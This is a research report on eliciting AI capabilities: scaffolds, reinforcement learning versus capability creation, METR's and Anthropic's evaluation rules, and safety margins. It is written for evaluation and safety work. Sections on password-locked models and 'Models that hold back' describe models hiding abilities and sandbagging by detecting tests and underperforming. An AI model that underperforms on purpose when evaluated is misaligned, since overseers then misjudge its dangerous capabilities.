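A model that can program can also improve its own scaffold. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that proposes changes to its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions that later ones can build on. The agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% with no change to the underlying model's weights.

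The first version had little more than a command line and a file editor, so part of the gain probably came from catching up with scaffolds people had already written. But the agent found those improvements without an engineer designing them.

Models now do something similar in the middle of a task. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold in which the model can write and run its own code. For each game, Astra built tools to read the board, predict what would happen and search for a good sequence of moves. In a maze with guards, it began with a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to deal with moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

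ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad. For elicitation, though, a model's ability to write the tools it needs is important. Testers may then only have to give it a place to run code and enough time, and a specially designed scaffold becomes less valuable.

### Do the gains multiply?

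Combining techniques can help much more than using one. In Davidson and colleagues' review, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text improved its results on mathematics tests as much as increasing its training compute more than 67-fold would have. When the model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the equivalent increase was more than 2,000-fold on two of the tests. Davidson and colleagues considered it an open question how much all the techniques could achieve together.

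Measuring each technique separately and multiplying the gains can easily overestimate the total. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, weaker reasoning, tools, scaffolding and other conditions together leave only 12% of a model's full performance. They warn that the conditions aren't independent, and several of their factors also include a change of model. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results show how strongly the conditions can interact. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27 points in the Standard harness but only two in the Provider Adapter, where the score was already close to the limit.

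The same caution applies to METR's tasks. If a better scaffold made GPT-5's horizon 1.5 times longer, and perfect selection among several attempts made it 2.3 times longer, multiplying the two gains would make it about 3.5 times longer. That is 1.8 doublings, or six and a half months of progress at the latest pace. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because both changes would help most with the tasks GPT-5 already completes some of the time.

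## Does further training bring out abilities or create them?

Further training does both, but small amounts of it mostly bring out what a model can already do. RL usually makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. But RL and training on a stronger model's solutions have both also produced abilities that researchers couldn't find in the original model. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, so it is a weak guide to the much larger RL runs at the leading companies.

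### Why the ceiling depends on the answer

If a little further training only brings out abilities that a model gained in pretraining, the model may be far more capable than tests suggest, and anyone who can fine-tune it can reach its full capability without much training. If the training instead teaches the model those abilities, the result is better described as a new model, and its limits depend on how good the new training is.

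This report counts fine-tuning as elicitation when it takes little compute, but the amount of compute doesn't always show whether training created an ability or brought it out. A short fine-tuning run on a stronger model's solutions can teach a model something new, while an RL run that uses far more compute may mostly make existing behaviour more frequent. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that both fine-tuning and RL can either make reachable behaviour more likely or widen the range of behaviour a model can reach.

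### The pass@k test

One way to tell the difference is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If RL only made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, the original should eventually solve the same problems as the trained version.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They compared models before and after RL. Most of the original models were base models, which have had only pretraining. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them.

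An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 15% chance per attempt on each of 70 problems, and no chance on another 30. RL raises the chance to 45% on 63 of the 70 problems, but the model loses the ability to solve the other seven:

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 57.2% |
| 16 | 64.8% | 63.0% |
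| 256 | 70.0% | 63.0% |

These numbers resemble one of the real results. On 821 competition problems that the model hadn't trained on, RL raised the one-attempt score of Qwen2.5-7B from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered its 256-attempt score from 69.1% to 63.9%.

The trained models also solved few problems that their base models had missed. On the 2024 AIME, an RL-trained model solved 19 of 30 problems at least once. Its base model solved all 19 and four more. In one batch of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one problem that the base model had missed but failed on four that the base model had solved.

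After RL, Qwen2.5-7B solved 28% of the competition problems in one attempt, while the base model solved 69% when given 256 attempts at each. If base models set the limit, RL had reached less than half of it.

The evidence that RL doesn't widen the range of solvable problems is stronger than the evidence that RL narrows it. A third of the way through the same training run, the one-attempt score was already 25.1% and the 256-attempt score had only fallen to 68.3%. Yue and colleagues also compared six RL methods on these problems. Three of them ended above the base model at 256 attempts, by at most 0.6 points.

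### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 1,024 times on each problem would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. A high score after many attempts can therefore overstate a model's ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. It proposes a stricter score that counts a correct answer only if another model also judges the reasoning correct.

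Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the base model's solutions to 25 simple word problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also removed the 12 of 30 AIME problems that the model could guess without working them out, and saw a similar pattern in the remaining 18. In programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests, the base models still overtook the RL-trained ones. Guessing probably inflates some of the scores, but it doesn't explain the whole result.

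### How little has to change

Other experiments also suggest that RL often makes small changes with large effects. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 word problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. In a related experiment, much of the early gain came from learning to format answers properly, though longer training also improved the reasoning somewhat.

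*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) combines a base model with its RL-trained version. The base model writes the solution, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' preferred next tokens differ. There, the RL-trained model supplies the token. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL, and the combination solved more problems in 256 attempts than the RL-trained model did.

RL may still have taught the model something substantial, since those few tokens may include the most important decisions in a solution. In one example, the base model missed an overlap between two groups of solutions, while the RL-trained model checked for it.

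Some of the gain is also available without further training. The method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) uses extra inference compute to favour answers that the base model was already likely to give, and it nearly matched RL with one attempt per problem. But *What RL Brings to Reasoning* finds that this method doesn't consistently reproduce the gain on AIME problems; the base model's most likely solution isn't always a good one.

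### Why RL can lose abilities

In a typical RL run, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that if even one of the eight succeeds, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-attempt score, but it still pushes the model towards the solutions it finds most often. Less common approaches become rarer, including some that the model needs for other problems.

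A mathematics model with seven billion parameters was trained for 20 passes through the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

A model can also gain new abilities while the total number of problems it can solve falls. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained it only on problems that had gone unsolved in eight attempts, its 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

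I find this convincing as an explanation of the losses, but less convincing as evidence of new abilities. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem would fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, so some of the new successes may only have been very unlikely before. The full method also gained little at 256 attempts. Scores rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, or three more problems out of 30, and by at most 0.4 points on the other three benchmarks.

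The effect of RL also depends on the model it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to an unfinished pretrained model improved its scores at both one and 32 attempts. When the model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same questions, RL slightly lowered the 32-attempt score. Perhaps the fine-tuning had already supplied the useful approaches, and RL only selected among them.

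### Abilities the base model didn't show

RL has a basic difficulty with problems that the model always fails. GRPO, the RL method in many of these experiments, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / spread of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues avoided this by penalising wrong answers even when no attempt was right.

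Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher model instead. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to ten problems it could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, then applied RL. The average 256-attempt score ended 9.8 points above the base models', while ordinary RL left it 0.5 points below. We can't attribute the whole gain to RL, because the 60 or so teacher solutions may have contained methods that the models lacked.

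RL also seems to have created new abilities without a teacher in some cases. *ProRL* (2025) trained models with RL for longer than usual, which, according to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), extended what they could solve on some visual puzzles that the base model did poorly on. *RL Grokking Recipe* also tested a model with four billion parameters on its own family of synthetic puzzles. The model had no complete successes in 128 attempts, but after RL in several stages, it solved all of the test puzzles.

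These results are consistent with the finding that ordinary RL rarely widens a model's range of abilities, because the training and the tasks were different. The synthetic puzzles were designed to require new strategies, whereas most mathematics benchmarks contain problems similar to ones in the pretraining data. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved but suggests that new abilities are most likely on tasks near the edge of what the base model can do.

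A controlled experiment gives some idea of how RL might create an ability. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what its pretraining had contained. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. At first RL made the individual steps the model had learned in pretraining more reliable. Later in RL, the model began to combine several steps into new shortcuts, which it reused on other problems.

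Better reliability alone can look like a new ability on a long task. Suppose a model gets each step of a 50-step task right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail even if given 256 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 98% per step, it completes the task more than a third of the time. RL could therefore greatly lengthen a model's time horizon without teaching it any new step.

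### What can a thousand examples teach?

The s1 model is one of the best-known cases of a large change from a small amount of fine-tuning. Its developers fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples chosen from 59,000, as *s1* (2025) describes. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 chips, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), and would cost a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices. Blocking the token that ends the model's reasoning and adding the word "Wait" made it reason for longer, which raised its scores.

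The subtitle of *LIMO* (2025), "Less is More for Reasoning", makes a similar point. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) treats both papers as evidence that simple fine-tuning can elicit long step-by-step reasoning.

A thousand examples seem far too few to teach competition mathematics from nothing, so the model must already have had most of the knowledge. But the examples came from a stronger model, and a long worked solution can teach a method as well as a habit of checking one's work. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Such training, called distillation, can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve. But it often uses far more than a thousand examples, so the result doesn't show that s1's training had the same effect.

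*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* reports that different base models gain very different amounts from this kind of fine-tuning, and that models with up to three billion parameters don't consistently benefit. This fits the idea that the examples bring out an ability that only some models have, but small models might also just be worse at learning long chains of reasoning. Giving the model many attempts before and after fine-tuning would test the idea more directly.

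I think s1's fine-tuning mostly improved when and how a strong model used abilities it already had. It probably also added some new methods, but there is no good estimate of how many.

### Models with a password

In all these cases, nobody knows in advance what the original model could do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Because the password still worked, they knew how well each model could do.

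On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often restored most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains much less information. Fine-tuning on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had a different password.

Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own hidden level, however many examples they had. Their advantage over Llama 7B is good evidence of elicitation, because the examples weren't that good. But the shortfall means that tests could underestimate a model that is better than every available teacher.

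RL could also unlock a model without good examples if the model sometimes succeeded by chance. In programming, RL recovered most of the hidden performance. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, and it failed completely when the locked model produced random tokens. These failures have the same cause as GRPO's difficulty with problems that the model always fails, but here the researchers knew that the model had the ability. A failed RL run therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

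Real hidden abilities may be harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to perform well on the tasks and then locked them, which probably made the abilities easier to recover. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) warns that success on a model that is easy to unlock is weak evidence about future, more capable ones.

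Researchers have since built locks intended to make a model's abilities harder to recover than ordinary password locks do. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compares elicitation methods on password-locked models, including some with a lock based on a technique called circuit breaking. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that this kind of lock uses further training to make the model's internal activity, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing.

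### A working criterion

The amount of information that a model has to take in offers another way to separate eliciting from teaching. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how much worse the model predicts each training answer, just before learning from it, than the finished model predicts new answers:

information absorbed = sum over all examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

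Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.5. The first gets there after ten examples, so it absorbs at most 15 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples and absorbs about 7,500 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second absorbs at least 500 times as much information.

A model may need very little information from training if it only has to find out what the user wants. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which. But learning the right format also counts as information, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The total amount of information also depends on the training method. Their paper illustrates the idea with toy cases rather than real language models.

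A reasonable working criterion is that training elicits an ability if the original model already shows it within a practical number of attempts, or if a few examples bring it out on many problems they don't cover. Training teaches an ability if the original model keeps failing and the improvement takes a lot of new information. By this criterion, fine-tuning elicits the abilities of password-locked models, RL on the synthetic puzzles probably taught a new one, and s1 is somewhere in between.

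The criterion is vague about new combinations of old steps, as in the symbol-rewriting experiment. It is also vague about prompts. Greenblatt and colleagues would accept a prompt that asks the model to act as a professional translator, but not one that contains a whole French–English dictionary, and many prompts fall between the two.

There is also no natural limit on the number of attempts. With enough of them, even random typing would produce a correct proof. The limit should depend on what someone could realistically afford. Epoch AI allowed $300 for each attempt on the Erdős problems, and at that rate 256 attempts could cost up to $76,800 per problem. As inference gets cheaper, a model will have more latent capability by this standard, even without further training.

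## Can hidden capability be measured before the next scale-up?

Evaluators can measure part of a model's hidden capability. They can show that the model can do certain tasks, but they can't rule out that someone will find a way to get more out of it. So they fix the failures that are easy to fix, add a safety margin for later improvements, and test again before the margin runs out. The size of the margin is mostly guesswork, because there is little data on how much a model's results improve in the months after its release.

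### Why a failed test proves so little

A failure shows only that a model didn't succeed with one prompt, scaffold and budget. Testers can rule out bad luck by repeating the attempt. If a model fails 300 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is below 1% with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to that setup, and the model might succeed on its first attempt with a different scaffold.

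METR (2024) acknowledges in its guidelines for capability elicitation that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce large gains within a week. Suppose each strategy had a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. A team that tried five would have a 5% chance of finding an improvement, and a team that tried 100 would have a 63% chance. Failure after five strategies would therefore be very weak evidence about what a team trying 100 would find.

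METR had about ten days to test OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. Small changes to the scaffold improved the results substantially, and many of the failures that remained at the end looked fixable, so METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. More time doesn't always solve this problem. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes drawn out hidden abilities long after a model's release.

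METR's guidelines therefore aim more modestly to estimate what a model could do with a plausible amount of further work after training. How much work is plausible depends on who has the model. Someone with a stolen copy can fine-tune it, whereas an ordinary user can often change only the prompts and tools. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, adds that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. The same model has more latent capability for a well-funded group than for a lone amateur, so a test should match the user it is meant to cover.

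### Which failures count?

METR's procedure starts with basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold. After improving the agent on development tasks, evaluators run it on separate test tasks and treat each remaining failure according to how easily someone could fix it:

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left | Fix it and rerun the task, correct it and continue, or count the run as a success |
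| Real | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and accept what remains |

A failure should count as spurious only if an attentive person could spot and correct it without expert knowledge, and if it recurs in the same direction. An agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are probably has a bad habit, but if it sometimes overestimates too, it may just be a poor judge of difficulty.

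These decisions can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 test tasks, and 20 of its 50 failures are spurious. If it succeeds on 12 of those 20 when they are fixed and rerun, its score rises to 62%. Counting all 20 as successes raises it to 70%. With a typical slope for METR's curve, the time horizon becomes about twice as long at 62% and more than three times as long at 70%. At 3.6 months per doubling, the difference between the two methods equals two and a half months of progress. Counting the spurious failures as successes is quicker than rerunning the tasks, and more cautious when the main worry is underestimating a dangerous ability.

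The guidelines also list warning signs. An agent that often fails easy tasks probably needs better elicitation. One that does much better on the development tasks than the test tasks may have a scaffold that suits only the development tasks. Evaluators have some discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but METR treats choices that significantly lower the total score as evidence of gaming.

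At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR suggests testing both claims afterwards by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the projection with what agents later achieve. These checks would be more informative than the declaration, because a team could miss an obvious improvement and still sign in good faith.

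METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. In its *Autonomy evals guide*, METR says it hopes a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month, but warns that finding and correcting failures during the final test may take a lot of work.

AISI's protocol applies the rules of ordinary experiments to elicitation. Researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep test material out of the data they use to improve the model. They also record the techniques that didn't help.

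Without those records, a lucky score can be mistaken for a real improvement. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, and researchers try 20 useless techniques on 100 tasks each. On average, the best of the 20 will score about 59% by chance. A colleague who saw that score would think the technique worked unless they also saw the other 19. Retesting the technique on new tasks would also show that it doesn't help, which is a good reason for METR's separate set of test tasks.

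### Models that hold back

A model can also score low because a developer trained it to fail particular tests, or because it detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Extra attempts don't help if it underperforms every time. The score is still a lower bound, but it may be much further below the model's real ability than evaluators expect.

METR argues that active elicitation makes it harder to cheat an evaluation by training a model to fail its specific tasks. Evaluators can test their elicitation methods on password-locked models, which are trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting recovered the hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a coding task only fine-tuning worked on the most resistant models. Evaluators should therefore fine-tune where their access allows it, although a method that unlocks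 these models may not work on a model that has learned to hold back in some other way.

Sandbagging could distort the capability trend as well as individual scores. If newer models detect tests more often and underperform when they do, measured progress will be slower than real progress.

### What a published result should include

Readers need a description of the test setup to judge how close a score comes to a model's best, but academic papers often omit it. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers they examined gave the date of the evaluation, yet 52.5% of the abstracts presented their findings as being about "AI" in general.

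The median paper tested models 10.45 ECI points below the best one available at the time, or about nine months behind at 14 points a year. But Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three months. Some of the larger gap may come from wrong date estimates, though researchers who report dates may also be more careful about which models they test.

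Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, for reporting the model and how testers ran it. The next team can use it to see which tools or settings nobody has tried, though the checklist doesn't reveal hidden capability itself. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so their results can't show how many published conclusions would change.

### Anthropic's rule for testing again

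Any result becomes less informative as models and methods improve. Anthropic's earlier policies therefore required new tests after either a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last full assessment or a set period of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. That period was three months in the first policy, from 2023, and six months in the 2025 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

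The rule needed both parts because a model's abilities can grow through more training or through better use of the training it already has. Anthropic could estimate effective compute but had no good measure of progress in elicitation, so it used elapsed months instead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. If tests came too late, a model with a hidden ability could have passed that level without anyone noticing.

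At the growth rates of 10× to 30× a year given earlier, effective compute quadruples in five to seven months, so the two parts of the rule would have required new tests about equally often. But by Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single new technique could improve performance more than a fourfold increase in compute would, at least on the tasks it helped with. If someone discovered such a technique just after a test, the calendar rule might not require a test of its effect for another six months.

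Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It centres on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models, and sets rules for the reports' timing, redaction and external review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers.

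Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, based on the pace of progress. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause.

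Unlike the old 4× rule, which measured how much had changed since the last test, this threshold measures how quickly things are changing. It can give a warning before any model passes a test of a specific dangerous ability. However, if Anthropic's evaluators got better at elicitation from one model to the next, the measured pace would rise even if the models improved as steadily as before.

### How quickly does a measurement go out of date?

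METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, those of the best models would have doubled by then.

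The delay matters more as progress speeds up:

| Length of the study | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1× | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 6 months | 1.8× | 3.2× | 10× |

Suppose a six-month elicitation study doubles the horizon of the model that was best when the study began. If horizons double every seven months, the old model with the new methods is still slightly ahead of the newest model with ordinary methods. If they double every 3.6 months, the newest model's horizon is about 1.6 times as long as the old model's, even with the new methods applied to the old model. In that case, developers surpassed the hidden capability before the study finished revealing it.

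Evaluators can keep some of the benefit if their methods also work on the next model. They can develop prompts, tools and fine-tuning data while the next model is in training, then spend a few weeks adapting them. They can also test unfinished versions, but these may lack the later RL that makes a model reliable on long tasks. Staff time is also limited, and METR says its time-horizon measurements may come some time after a release and that it may skip some models.

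A safety margin has to cover both the hidden capability and the wait until the next test. In terms of time horizons, it can take this form:

warning level = danger level / (*g* × 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup>)

Here *g* is how many times longer the horizon would be with better elicitation, *T* is the time until the next test and *d* is the doubling time for the developer's best models. If the danger level were a 200-hour horizon and *g* were 1.5, the warning levels would be:

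| Time between tests | Doubling time | Measured horizon that should trigger a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 months | 74 hours |
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 42 hours |
| 2 months | 3.6 months | 91 hours |

METR's trend line had reached about 44 hours by late November 2026, so a developer at that level who tested every six months would already be past the warning level. Testing every two months would allow a much smaller margin. The formula applies to a developer that keeps releasing new models. For a single model whose weights don't change, the margin can be smaller, because only later progress in elicitation counts.

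The 200 hours and the 1.5 are only illustrative. METR has outlined research that could help set such margins, and the most useful number would be how much existing models have typically improved after release.

### Seeing an ability early in smaller models

Developers can also try to predict what the next model will do before they train it. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends running important tests on smaller or weaker models and working out how the score rises with effective compute. This is fairly easy if the score rises steadily, but it fails if every existing model scores at chance, because those scores can't be used to predict when the ability will appear.

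*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution. When the researchers fine-tuned small models on a task, the ability appeared at a smaller scale than without fine-tuning. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data, measured how far this moved the point at which the ability appeared, and used the pattern to predict how large a model would have to be to show the ability when given just a few examples in the prompt.

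Suppose a model needs one unit of training compute to learn a task from 10,000 examples, two units to learn it from 1,000, and four to learn it from 100. If each tenfold cut in data keeps doubling the compute required, a model trained with eight units should need only ten examples, which fit easily into a prompt. A developer whose largest model was trained with four units can therefore expect that, after the next doubling of compute, ordinary users will be able to get the model to do the task by prompting it.

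Snell and colleagues tested the method on four standard benchmarks that larger open models were already known to succeed on. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models with up to four times as much compute would show the ability. A fourfold rise takes about ten months at the current growth in training compute, or five to seven months if gains in training efficiency are included. If the method worked reliably, that would be enough warning to prepare a test.

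This prediction method may not work as well now, because the experiments used small pretrained models and short questions, while much of the recent progress has come from RL and from agents that work for hours. A developer that changes its training method between models also breaks the pattern the prediction depends on. Still, the result supports AISI's suggestion that elicitation experiments could be a cheap way to forecast future models, since a weak model with a lot of help can show what a stronger one will do with less help.

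### A forecast that can now be checked

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation. It first predicts how the best models' Elo ratings, which are based on people choosing the better of two models' answers, will rise with release date. It then uses the relationship between Elo ratings and benchmark scores to predict agents' scores.

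They predicted that at the beginning of 2026, simple agents would solve 54% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would solve 87%. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a score of 80.8%, averaged over 25 trials, for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The forecast for the best agents was about six points too high, a good result for a prediction made a year ahead.

The forecast for simple agents was much too low. Claude Opus 4.5 had already scored about 74% by the end of 2025 on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard for mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between simple and highly elicited agents, but the actual gap was about seven. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the highly elicited score comes from a newer model, Opus 4.6.

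One likely reason is that developers trained their models to do what elaborate scaffolds had done. The authors had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for the growing use of inference compute. Part of the gap may also have disappeared because scores near the top of a benchmark are hard to raise, especially if some of the tests are faulty. Whatever the causes, the size of the elicitation gap in early 2025 was a bad guide to its size a year later.

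### Better models or better methods?

A trend line can't show how much of the progress comes from elicitation. Suppose that models and methods both improve steadily:

log<sub>2</sub>(horizon) = *a* + *b* × (date of the model) + *c* × (date of the method)

Evaluators normally test each new model with the newest methods, so the two dates are the same and the slope of the trend is *b* + *c*. A doubling time of 3.6 months means the sum is 3.3 doublings a year. Better models could account for all of it, or they could contribute two doublings a year and better methods 1.3. In the second case, last year's model would have a horizon about 2.5 times longer with this year's methods. Both possibilities produce the same trend line, so adding more points to it can't distinguish them.

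Marcus makes a similar criticism of METR's chart. He thinks much of the recent advance comes from code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses rather than from larger models. METR found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own plain scaffolds, which is evidence against harnesses having a large recent effect on its tasks. But METR compared scaffolds from the same period, so it didn't measure how much methods had improved over the years.

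An experiment could separate the two by testing old and new models with both old and new methods. The results might look like these invented horizons:

| | Last year's methods | This year's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 1 hour | 1.5 hours |
| This year's model | 4 hours | 12 hours |

An ordinary trend line would include only the 1-hour and 12-hour results, a gain of 3.6 doublings. Two of those doublings come from switching to the new model with the old methods, and the other 1.6 come from then applying the new methods. The new methods add 0.6 doublings to the old model.

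The 1.5 hours is the important number for measuring hidden capability before the scale-up. Even evaluators who already had this year's methods could have found only another half hour in last year's model. Most of the benefit of those methods appeared only once a model was strong enough to use them, so even a perfect measurement of the old model would have predicted the new one poorly.

In this experiment, evaluators should spend equal time adapting the new methods to each model, since the best scaffold for one model may not suit another. They should leave out anything that came from the new model, such as its worked solutions or a scaffold it wrote, because nobody could have used these on the old model before the new one existed. Both models should have the same budget, and the tasks should be unpublished so that the new model can't have seen the answers in training.

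The experiment would also need many tasks. With a typical slope for METR's curve, a method that makes the horizon 1.5 times longer raises the success rate on tasks near the horizon from 50% to about 57%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, evaluators would need about 740 independent attempts in each of the four cells. Testing whether a method helps the new model more than the old one would take about twice as many attempts per cell to detect a difference of the same size.

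METR's original suite probably wouldn't reliably distinguish two methods, because many of its tasks are far too easy or too hard to show a difference, and repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. Adding tasks of the right difficulty would help more than adding attempts.

Developers' withdrawal of old models also makes this harder. When METR (2026) moved to its enlarged set of tasks, it left out more than half of its models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed scaffold changes. Developers could solve the availability problem by letting evaluators keep using old models. Repeating the experiment with each new generation would then show how much an existing model typically gains from a year of better methods. Evaluators could base their safety margins on that figure.
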